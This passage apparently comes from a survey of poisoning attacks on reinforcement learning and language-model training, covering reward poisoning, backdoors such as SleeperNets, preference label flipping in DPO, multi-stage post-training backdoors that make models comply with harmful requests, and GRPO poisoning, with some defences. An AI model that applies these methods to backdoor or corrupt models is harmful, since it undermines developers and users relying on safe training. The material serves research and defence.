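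Each round contains a bilevel problem like the one for a stored dataset. The rounds are linked because $\pi_{j+1}$ plays the games that produce $O_{j+1}$, so the attacker in round $k$ has to choose corruptions for data that will depend on those corruptions.

According to Sun and colleagues, lowering the victim's return is usually harder than teaching it a given policy, because the attacker must first find out which behaviour earns a low return in an environment it does not know. An attacker with a target policy can directly compute how far the victim's policy is from it.

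To make the problem solvable, Sun and colleagues drop every loss after the next update:

$$\min_{\check O_k}\; L_A(\pi_{k+1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\pi_k,\check O_k), \qquad U(O_k,\check O_k)\le\epsilon.$$

This greedy attack ignores how the corruption carries through later updates and how it changes the data the victim will collect. The second effect is the sampling term of the bandit gradient. A separate rule decides which rounds to corrupt. The greedy corruption always stays within the limits of the original problem, but it can be optimal only if the change that does the most harm now also does the most harm later.

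### Finding a harmful update

In Sun and colleagues' method, VA2C-P, the attacker keeps a copy of the victim so that it can compute the result of an update before the victim makes it. A white-box attacker copies the victim's parameters. A black-box attacker knows the victim's algorithm but not its parameters, so it trains its own copy on the same data that the victim receives.

The attacker also has to judge whether a policy is bad without running it. For this it trains a critic, a network that estimates the return to expect from each state. The victim may have a critic of its own, but that one learns from false rewards, whereas the attacker sees the rewards before altering them. The attacker estimates the effect of a corruption by averaging

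$$\frac{\check\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\,\big(G - \tilde V(s)\big)$$

over the actions in the current data. Here $\check\pi$ is the policy after the corrupted update, $G$ is the true discounted reward that followed action $a$, and $\tilde V$ is the critic's estimate. Suppose the victim takes some action half the time, and the reward that followed it was 3 below the critic's estimate. If a corruption would raise the action's probability to 0.8, the action counts $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times and contributes −4.8 instead of −3. The attacker uses PGD to look for the corruption that makes this average as low as possible.

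For a simple learner, the attacker can compute the gradient from a formula. For other learners, the attacker estimates it by changing one reward slightly, simulating the victim's update, and repeating this for every reward. With 80 rewards in a round, one PGD step takes 80 simulated updates, plus one more to check the result. Corrupting a single real update with ten PGD steps therefore takes 810 simulated updates.

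### Choosing the vulnerable updates

To decide which rounds to corrupt, Sun and colleagues introduce the stability radius of an update, the smallest corruption that changes the resulting policy by more than $\delta$:

$$\phi_\delta = \inf\big\{\epsilon : \text{some } \check O \text{ with } U(O,\check O)\le\epsilon \text{ gives } d_{\max}(\pi',\check\pi') > \delta\big\}.$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy after a clean update, $\check\pi'$ is the policy after a corrupted one, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest difference between their action probabilities in any state.

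The radius can vary greatly for the same learner. For example, a news site shows headline A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise shows B. After each showing, it adds $r(1-p)$ to $\theta$ if it showed A, or subtracts $rp$ if it showed B, where $r$ is the reward. If the true reward is zero, a clean update leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The table gives the smallest false reward, positive or negative, that moves $p$ by 0.05.

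| Probability of A | Headline shown | Stability radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A or B | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | A | 14.9 |
| 0.95 | B | 0.79 |

A confident learner is hard to influence when it takes its usual actions but much easier when it explores, so an attacker with a limited number of corruptions should save them for exploration rounds.

A large radius also limits how much a small corruption can lower the victim's return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a corruption too small to change any state's action probabilities by more than 0.01 lowers the return by at most about six times the largest advantage, which is the most that any action can be better or worse than the policy's average.

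In every round, VA2C-P finds the best corruption of size $\epsilon$ and measures how much it would change the policy, which avoids computing the radius itself. It then compares this change with those from earlier rounds. Suppose the attacker may corrupt 300 of 1,000 rounds and has used 100 by round 500. It has 200 left for the remaining 500, so it corrupts the current round if the change ranks in the top 40 percent so far. This rule needs no forecast of future data, but it assumes that later rounds will be about as vulnerable as earlier ones.

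### What the attack achieved

Sun and colleagues tested four algorithms that learn a policy directly: vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO. The five environments were balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and controlling three simulated robots. They averaged each result over ten random seeds. They compared the VA2C-P attack with three baselines: no attack, random changes to the rewards in randomly chosen rounds, and a version of VA2C-P that found corruptions in the same way but chose the rounds at random.

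Both versions of the attack lowered the victim's reward more than random changes did, and choosing the vulnerable rounds lowered it further in almost every case. The black-box attack also worked, though less well. An attacker who could alter states, actions or rewards, and picked the most vulnerable of these in each round, did considerably better than one who could alter only one of the three.

Random poisoning had little effect in many cases, and sometimes it helped the victim learn. A false reward can push the victim towards an action that happens to lead to a good outcome. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the same corruption may do more damage to a reinforcement learner than to a supervised model, but that a specific result is harder to produce.

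They also tried to teach the victim to always go right in CartPole and LunarLander. VA2C-P succeeded, but altering each state with FGSM failed in most cases, even with much larger changes and full knowledge of the victim's parameters. Behzadan and Munir had earlier used this FGSM attack successfully against DQN agents.

DQN and policy-gradient agents differ in how they choose actions. Suppose FGSM raises the target action from second place to first. A DQN agent that is not exploring then takes it every time. A policy-gradient agent draws its action at random, so if the target action's probability is now 0.51, the agent still does something else 49 percent of the time. The chance that it takes the target action ten times in a row is about 0.1 percent. An attacker can fool a classifier by pushing an input across a decision boundary, but a policy-gradient agent has no such boundary, so the attacker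 has to move the target action's probability most of the way to 1.

### Letting the learner do the work

VA2C-P requires a copy of the victim and often more computation than the victim's own training. The attack in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires neither. Its attacker knows only the sets of states and actions, and poisons the rewards by a fixed rule. The paper calls the resulting environment an adversarial MDP.

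The attack relies on the victim being good at learning. The paper assumes that in any fixed environment, with probability at least $1-p$, the victim finds a nearly optimal policy and takes the best action on all but a small share $\delta$ of its steps. If the attacker changes only the rewards of actions that look bad in the false environment, and actions are discrete, it corrupts at most a share

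$$(1-p)\,\delta + p$$

of all steps on average. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, that is about 6 percent. As in the bandit attacks, a competent victim soon stops taking the penalized actions and leaves the attacker with little to do.

Adding false rewards at random moments does not work in the same way. If every episode lasts 200 steps and the attacker subtracts 1 from the reward on a random tenth of those steps, every policy loses 20 per episode on average, so the best policy remains the best.

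The paper proposes two better rules, both based on a policy that the attacker generates at random:

- *Action evasion* penalizes the action that the random policy would take in each state, so the victim learns to avoid it.
- *Action inducing* penalizes every other action, so the victim learns to imitate the random policy.

Whether action evasion or action inducing works better depends on the environment. Suppose the only route to a maze's exit passes ten crossroads with four directions each, and a single wrong turn leads to a dead end. Action evasion rules out one random direction at each crossroads, so the chance that it blocks the correct direction at least once is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94 percent. In an open field, a victim that may not go north from one square can walk around it, so action evasion has little effect. Action inducing works better there, because an agent that follows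 random directions is unlikely to reach the exit.

The paper tested these attacks on eight control tasks and six algorithms, including DQN variants, PPO and SAC. The attacker could corrupt between 0.5 and 20 percent of training steps. Attacks were judged by the best policy the victim found at any point in training, which is a strict measure. In most cases the victim learned almost as well under random-time poisoning as without an attack, while at least one of the other two rules usually made it perform much worse. Exceptions included LunarLander with one version of DQN, perhaps because that victim did not learn efficiently in the false environment. In MountainCar, victims rarely took the penalized actions after the first few epochs, as expected from the argument.

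Although the attack corrupted few steps, each false reward had to be larger than the range of average rewards per step, and weaker changes had little effect. The attacker also cannot choose what the victim learns, only make it likely to be bad. In a comparison adapted to the setting of Sun and colleagues, the paper reports that its attack did more damage with less computation. Randomly poisoning individual rewards was useless or even helped the victim, but consistently enforcing a random policy was a good attack because the consistency gave the victim something to learn.

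### Backdoors

A backdoor attack aims to make the victim behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and then take an action the attacker has chosen. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training data and changes the rewards in that data.

Earlier attacks gave a fixed reward of $+c$ for the attacker's chosen action and $-c$ for any other. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that in some environments no value of $c$ works. Suppose the trigger is a tag in a new user's profile, and the attacker wants the video service to show tagged users the clip instead of the episode. With $c = 1$, the clip is worth 1 and the episode is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the attack succeeds. But if returning users clicked three times instead of twice, the episode would be worth 1.7 and the attack would fail.

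A larger $c$ helps in this example but can distort the victim's normal behaviour. If 1 percent of states carry the trigger and $c$ is 40, a victim that has learned the chosen action collects an extra reward of 0.4 per step on average. A three-step detour then adds 1.2, which outweighs a true loss of 1, so the victim takes the detour even when it sees no trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues instead let the false reward depend on the victim's current policy. In a state with the trigger, the reward becomes

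$$\mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the chosen action and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under that policy. The subtraction cancels everything that follows, so the chosen action is always worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0. For the episode, the false reward is $0 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1.8$. If returning users clicked three times, it would be −2.7, and the total would still be 0.

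The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier. The new-user state is worth 1.8 without the tag, but only 1 with it to a victim that has learned the backdoor. Adding $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ to the previous reward makes up the difference, so the victim has no reason to seek or avoid triggers. Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy optimal under these rewards always takes the chosen action when the trigger is present, and is otherwise optimal in the true environment. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values exactly.

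In practice the attacker does not know $V$, so it waits until the victim finishes an episode and estimates $V$ by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state. It then inserts the triggers and false rewards before the victim learns from the episode. Because it works from completed episodes, the attacker does not need a model of the environment or any planning. It needs access to the computer on which the victim trains, but not to the victim's parameters.

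The table shows how often PPO agents took the chosen action when they saw the trigger, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives the return of the SleeperNets victim without the trigger, relative to that of an unattacked agent.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | Normal return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
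| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qbert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |

Rathbun and colleagues tested limited versions of TrojDRL and BadRL, two earlier attacks with fixed rewards. These versions could not change the victim's actions or use an optimized trigger. Because SleeperNets poisoned only while its success rate was below 100 percent, it needed triggers in just 0.001 percent of observations in Breakout and 0.0006 percent in the trading task.

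In a further test on Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues stopped cancelling future value but kept the correction to the previous reward. The attack still succeeded more than 95 percent of the time with 0.25 percent of observations poisoned, and it still beat the other two attacks, so the cancellation does not fully explain its success. The full attack can require very large false rewards where future values are high, and a victim that checks for outliers might notice them.

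Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, changed only the images that a PPO agent learned from, not its rewards. They used gradient matching, which can teach an image classifier one specific mistake. The attacker alters the images so that the victim's next update also makes the agent more likely to take a chosen action in one particular game state. Unlike the FGSM attack that failed against such agents, this changes the victim's parameters and can keep raising the action's probability over many updates.

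PPO discards games after learning from them, so a poisoned picture made for an earlier policy has no further use. The attacker has to make new ones for each version of the victim, which a classifier's attacker does not. In the game Seaquest, clean agents in the target state chose the action "up, right and fire" 72 percent of the time. When the attacker wanted agents to move left there and altered a quarter of the training pictures by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, agents moved left 93 percent of the time. Their average score also fell from 1,696 to 948, so the attack was not well hidden.

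Foley and colleagues' poisoning method failed against an agent whose parameters the attacker did not know. They altered every training image in Breakout using gradients from a different agent, and the victim never chose the action the attacker intended. Poisoned images for classifiers often still work when the victim starts from different weights. Here the two agents also see different games of Breakout, so their gradients have more opportunity to diverge.

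### Learning the environment during the attack

An attacker that wants to teach a complete target policy needs to know more about the environment, but it can sometimes learn what it needs while attacking. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* describes an attacker that alters rewards and next states. The attacker keeps a table of false rewards, a table of the Q-values it wants the victim to learn, and, for each state and action, a probability of replacing the true next state with a random reachable one. After each batch of the victim's experience, it adjusts all three by a small step that reduces total tampering while keeping the target action's Q-value the highest in each state.

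The attacker wants its Q-values to satisfy the Bellman equation and could penalize the squared error, but it can't estimate that error correctly from single observations. The squared error includes the square of the next state's expected value. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, its expected value is 5 and the correct square is 25, but squaring single observations gives 0 or 100, which average 50. Multiplying two independent observations would give the right average, but the victim takes an action once and moves on, so the attacker has only one.

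The method avoids the square by treating the false reward as the solution of a separate inner problem. After each observation, the attacker moves the false reward a little way towards

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\bar Q\big(s', \pi^\dagger(s')\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the table of intended Q-values and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The next state appears only once, so a single observation gives the right value on average.

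The attack worked in a small maze, where it taught a Q-learner to take a worse route at one square. But in this test the environment supplied a fresh observation of every state and action at each iteration, so the attacker never had to wait for the victim to explore. That wait was the main obstacle for the fixed attack on the five-state chain. The paper does not prove that the method converges.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do give a guarantee, for linear MDPs. Their attacker starts without the environment's parameters and works in two stages.

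1. For the first $T_1$ of $T$ episodes, it pays false rewards that make the target policy look best. To set them, it must know how much each action's next state is worth under the values it wants to create, and it estimates this by regression from what it sees. It never learns the full transition model.
2. Once the victim mostly follows the target policy, its episodes show what that policy truly earns. The attacker uses this record to set penalties for other actions, and then leaves the rewards of target actions almost alone.

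Apart from logarithmic factors, the total change to the rewards is at most of order

$$H T_1 + d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\left(\sqrt{T\,T_1} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right),$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $d$ is the number of features and $S$ sets the scale of the margin. A longer first stage means more tampering at the start but better estimates afterwards. With $T_1$ of order $\sqrt T$, the two terms in brackets are equal and the total grows as $T^{3/4}$. This is slower than $T$, so the share of corrupted reward tends to zero, though more slowly than for a white-box attacker facing a victim with regret of order $\sqrt T$.

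The formula is of little use for short attacks. With ten features and ten steps per episode, $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}$ is already 10,000. Even if every other constant is 1, it takes about a trillion episodes for the bound to drop below 10 per episode, the most that anyone could change. Real attacks may do much better than the bound.

The theorem also assumes that the victim is an optimistic learner that builds a model of its environment, and that the first stage of the attack succeeds. The attacker must know the features and work within a set of states that the victim cannot leave, and the data must cover that set well enough. If either stage fails its own test, the attacker learns only that this construction did not work, whereas if the white-box feasibility test fails, no attack can succeed at sublinear cost.

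### Stored data and world models

Some agents learn first from a stored log and then by acting. The attacker can alter the log once, as with a supervised dataset, and the victim's later exploration then causes the damage. *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, by Yu, Kang and Zhang, describes an attack that changes the rewards in 2 percent of the records and does not reduce the victim's performance until the victim starts learning online.

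The attack raises all of the victim's Q-values together. Suppose action A is truly worth 8 and a rarely tried action B is worth 2. A cautious learner estimates B too low, at 1, and avoids it. If the attack raises the estimates to 13 and 12, the victim still prefers A and passes any check of its behaviour. Once online, it takes A often, and genuine rewards bring that estimate back to 8. B, still at 12, now looks better, so the victim switches to an action it has little experience with. Yu and colleagues found rewards with this effect by bilevel optimization on a substitute learner, without access to the victim or the environment. The victim eventually recovers, because its online data are clean.

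An attacker can also influence an agent indirectly through its world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent uses these predictions to compare possible plans. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack TD-MPC2, an agent that uses model predictive control and compares 512 imagined three-step action sequences before each move. The attacker alters the recorded next states in the data used to fine-tune the model but leaves the rewards and actions unchanged.

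The altered data change the model, the model changes the plans, and the plans determine the return. Differentiating through this chain would take far too much computation, so the attack, called SWAAP, works in two steps. The attacker first searches for a world model that is close to the true dynamics but leads the planner to choose bad actions. It then uses gradient matching to alter the fine-tuning data so that training moves the victim's model toward this one. To guide the search, Hu and colleagues derive a formula for how the return changes with the model's parameters. The formula multiplies the change in each transition's log-probability by the reward and value that follow.

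The victim's model had already learned from a million clean transitions. Fine-tuning used 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter 10 percent. In twelve control tasks, SWAAP reduced the average return by 4 to 25 percent. The largest relative fall was in a task where a simulated dog runs. SWAAP reduced the return there from 637 to 478, while random changes to the data reduced it to 607. In two tasks, however, random changes did more damage than SWAAP.

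Installing the harmful model directly, which no data poisoner can do, reduced the dog's return to 270. Finding a harmful model is therefore only part of the attacker's problem. Some harmful models are hard to produce by altering a few hundred records, and the search for one doesn't account for this difficulty.

At the settings used in the main experiments, a detector that looked for unusual prediction errors did little better than chance on the two tasks where Hu and colleagues tested it. Discarding the records with the largest errors made matters worse on a walking task, possibly because this removed clean data instead of altered records. Most of the attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the model's architecture, starting weights and training loss. Enlarging the fine-tuning set without altering more records weakened the attack but did not eliminate it.

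## Language models trained on preferences and rewards

Developers train a language model in several stages, which pose different problems for an attacker. Some stages use a dataset that is complete before training begins, like those that Biggio and colleagues poisoned. In others, the model writes the answers it learns from, so one corrupted update affects the data for the next, as in a bandit problem.

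### Static and sequential stages

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word of a text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on stored prompts $x$ and good answers $y$ by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. This is ordinary supervised learning, so poisoning the stored data is a bilevel problem.

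The next stage often uses preferences. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the one a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. It assumes that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

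so an answer that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the stored preference pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

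| Stage | What the model learns from | Answers fixed before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | good answers | yes |
| Reward model | preferences | yes |
| DPO | preferences | yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | scores for its own answers | no |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | pass or fail for its own answers | no |
| Repeated updates on user ratings | ratings of its own answers | only within one update |

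Even the sequential stages usually lack one difficulty of an MDP, which is that actions affect the next state. If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, an answer changes the model, but the next prompt still comes from the developer's list. The learner is then more like the headline bandit than the video service.

### Choosing which preferences to flip

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can reverse some labels in a stored preference set and wants DPO to produce a chosen target policy. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta}$. The features $\phi$ are fixed and known to the attacker, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

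Let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred answer in pair $i$ minus those of the other answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the current policy implies for the recorded preference. The pair contributes $-\beta(1-p)\,d_i$ to the gradient of the DPO loss, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. With the label reversed, it contributes $\beta p\,d_i$. The difference is

$$\beta p\,d_i + \beta(1-p)\,d_i = \beta d_i,$$

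and $p$ has dropped out. At $p = 0.73$ the contribution goes from $-0.27\beta d_i$ to $0.73\beta d_i$, and at $p = 0.5$ from $-0.5\beta d_i$ to $0.5\beta d_i$. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at every moment of training.

This removes the training run from the attacker's problem. A penalty on the weights makes the loss strongly convex, so training ends at the only point with zero gradient. To make that point the target $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker computes the clean gradient there, $g^\dagger$, and looks for the smallest set $F$ of labels with

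$$\sum_{i \in F} \beta d_i = -g^\dagger.$$

Suppose there is one feature, flipping each of four labels would shift the gradient by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the attacker needs a total shift of exactly 1.1. Flipping the first and third labels achieves this. With many features and labels, even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general, but this is the same kind of selection problem that Mei and Zhu met in stored datasets, and its difficulty does not depend on time.

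The formula also implies that one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, because the features have length at most 1. The attack therefore needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips, which is seven when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\|g^\dagger\| = 1.4$. It needs more if the shifts point in different directions. Ten shifts of length 0.2 add up to a length of 2 if they all point the same way, but to at most about 0.87 if the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 0.1 in absolute value.

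Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. The first uses a technique from integer lattice theory to look for the smallest set of flips, but it takes too much computation for large datasets. The second is greedy and repeatedly picks the label whose shift lines up best with what remains of the target. It provably finds the right set if the shifts are nearly perpendicular and the set is small.

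On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the seven labels that produced the target policy. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one about 0.0001. The policy retrained on the altered labels was about 0.224 away from the clean policy and only 0.012 from the target, measured by absolute differences in probability.

The researchers chose seven labels first and derived the target from them, so the test was guaranteed to have a solution. A real attacker would start with a behaviour and might find that no set of flips produces it. The result also depends on the log-linear policy. In a neural network, the shift from a flip changes as the weights change, so the equation applies only near the target, and training may end somewhere else. With a separate reward model, the shift is again constant if the reward is linear in the features, but the attacker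 would still have to predict how the corrupted scores affect reinforcement learning.

A defender can use the same formula. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the size of a shift doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so the defender can calculate it before training even if some labels are false. Their simplest defence removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would have the largest effect, where $K$ is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have changed.

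Removing good data can also move the gradient. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, the attacker can flip 100, the 100 largest shifts each have length 0.2, and the next largest has length 0.1. Without a defence, the attack moves the average gradient by at most 0.002. Trimming lowers that limit to about 0.001, but under the general bound the missing pairs could move the gradient by up to 0.003. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the removed pairs resemble the rest or the attacker has concentrated on them. In the experiments, too, trimming helped most when the flips were among the high-impact pairs.

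### Poisoning more than one stage

An attacker may be able to corrupt the data for several stages of post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attack planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

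Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2 percent) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90 percent. A further stage of clean DPO or clean PPO cut the rate to almost zero in every model. The backdoor seemed to be gone, but corrupting the preference data as well brought it back. The table shows results for the smallest model with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Success rate |
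|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Coordinated corruption across stages had a larger effect than corrupting a single stage, but only when most of the corruption was in the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues assign the same total budget to poisoning 1.5 percent of the DPO pairs alone and to poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusal examples plus 1 percent of the DPO pairs. These percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals may not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples.

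Coordinating the attacks mattered much more with PPO. Poisoning either 2 percent of the refusal examples or 5 percent of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect. Doing both succeeded against the larger models but failed against the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

PPO may be harder to poison than DPO because its training data depends on the policy being trained. A poisoned DPO pair contains the harmful answer, so training can make that answer more likely even if the model would never have written it. PPO can reward only what the model writes. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a corrupted reward model can rarely reward it. Poisoned fine-tuning data can make such answers common enough for PPO to reinforce. This doesn't explain why the smallest model resisted the attack, and Sanderson and colleagues leave the theory to future work.

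The order of the stages also mattered. A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO suppressed the backdoor so well that PPO could not revive it, but a backdoor from the DPO stage survived into PPO. Two attackers with different triggers helped each other little. In a test with DPO, Llama's answers averaged a quality score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Using both triggers gave about the same score as using the DPO attacker's alone.

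These attackers all chose examples at random and decided on the changes in advance, without observing the model. Each attacker therefore solved a static problem, and the stages interacted only through the model passed from one stage to the next.

### Users who can only rate answers

A chatbot user can usually approve or reject an answer but cannot write it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, ask what such a user can achieve if the developer later trains on the ratings. The user has to find prompts that sometimes get the wanted answer from the current model. The user cannot approve an answer the model never gives, and approving one it always gives teaches it little.

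A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 rated answers, 10 percent of which came from the attacker. On questions with two options, the model then chose an invented fact 51 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the prompts, up from 5 percent before training. The rate reached 97 percent when the attacker could also write the answers, so limiting the attacker to ratings weakened the attack but did not stop it.

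Genuine ratings did little to dilute the attack. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings had a measurable effect. When genuine ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1, the model still chose the false report about 73 percent of the time. It had chosen that report 34 percent of the time before the attack, though, so part of the 73 percent reflects guesswork.

These results are for a choice between two answers. When the model had to answer in its own words, attacks using invented facts and false news had no effect at the usual amounts of data. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the model repeated the false claims only 16 percent of the time. An attack that favoured an insecure way of writing code affected 60 percent of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than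 teach it something new. The main experiments used KTO, a training method for single ratings. With another method, DPO, the paper reports only 11 percent for two-option questions and 5 percent for open answers.

This study used simulated logs that stayed fixed during training, so it measured a single round. In a live service, the next round of answers would come from the altered model. Suppose the model gives the answer an attacker wants 2 percent of the time, and the attacker sends 1,000 prompts and approves the resulting 20 answers. If training raises the rate to 10 percent, the same 1,000 prompts would then produce 100 answers to approve. Honest users would also see the answer more often and could reject it, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

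The closest theoretical work on attacking a live training loop is *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The victim learns in an episodic MDP from comparisons between whole sequences of actions, and the attacker can intercept and change the results of those comparisons. The attacker makes every sequence that the target policy could not produce appear to have zero reward, and leaves the apparent reward of the other sequences unchanged.

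For example, a sequence with a true reward of 2 should beat a reference sequence with a reward of 0 in 88 percent of comparisons. The attacker replaces the result with a coin toss, so the sequence wins only half the time. This adapts Rakhsha and colleagues' fixed change of rewards to preferences, and it makes the target policy appear best to the victim. The attacker must know which sequences the target policy can produce. The proof also requires the reference sequence to have a reward of zero unless the target policy could produce it.

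### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace human judgement with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. An answer with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

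and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 3 of 12 answers pass, each of those has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

There are no preference labels here for an attacker to flip. Sanderson and colleagues therefore call GRPO robust to this kind of poisoning by construction, provided that a trusted organization runs the whole process. It is protected because the model writes the answers and the attacker cannot change the checker.

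*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) removed the first of these. In decentralized training, many computers write answers and share them, and each trains its own copy of the model on the whole collection. The checker tests only the format and the final result, while GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A dishonest participant can therefore submit a correct answer with something unwanted in its reasoning, and the honest participants' models learn both.

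The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one in four participants was dishonest. Within 40 updates, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained an irrelevant phrase that the attacker had inserted. In other tests, about 90 percent of answers used a false sum, just over half of programs loaded code the attacker chose, and answers more than doubled in length. Keeping the correct answers secret didn't help, because the attacker could estimate them from the model's most common answer.

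The attack was easier when the attacker controlled whole groups of answers. It failed at very low levels of dishonest participation when every participant contributed to the same groups, but it lost little of its effect when participants chose their own prompts, because the attacker had then supplied every answer used to calculate the advantage.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first checks whether the shared model could plausibly have written each word. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the foreign code, but not the false sum. The second uses a larger language model to judge each answer. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. If all participants used the same model and published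 their random seeds, others could reproduce an answer exactly and detect any change, but the study did not build such a system.

Attacks can also succeed when the checker hasn't been tampered with and a central operator runs the training. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only about 200 training prompts, roughly 2 percent of the data, and not the answers or the checker. These prompts tie the reward for a correct result to harmful behaviour. With the trigger present, the poisoned models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 60 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 percent for models trained on clean data. The poisoned models' performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

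Whoever runs the training system has more power than any of these attackers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that picks out a customer's preference records on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training the reward model. Automatic checking would remove those labels, but the platform could change the checker instead.

### From small MDPs to language models

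Researchers have gone further in extending simple attacks from small MDPs to language models than in extending adaptive ones. Yang, Lyu and colleagues tested their attack in simulations, not on a language model. Bose and colleagues applied their bounds, which cover attackers that respond to everything the learner does, to a reward model for helpfulness, but that model was linear and used features from BERT, a small pretrained network. The transformers that learned in context from falsified rewards were solving bandit problems and a five-by-five grid task.

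In the experiments on language models, most attackers prepared a fixed set of examples. The attack that lengthened answers came closest to being adaptive because it took its material from the model during training, but it accounted only for the current update. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks under equal limits on the five-state chain, but none of the language model studies did.

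The exponential advantage of adaptive attacks over fixed ones may not apply to language models trained on a list of prompts. It arose because a fixed attack had to wait for the victim to reach remote states, whereas the developer of a language model presents every prompt directly. Training on long tasks would bring back remote states, because a model's early actions determine which situations it encounters later.
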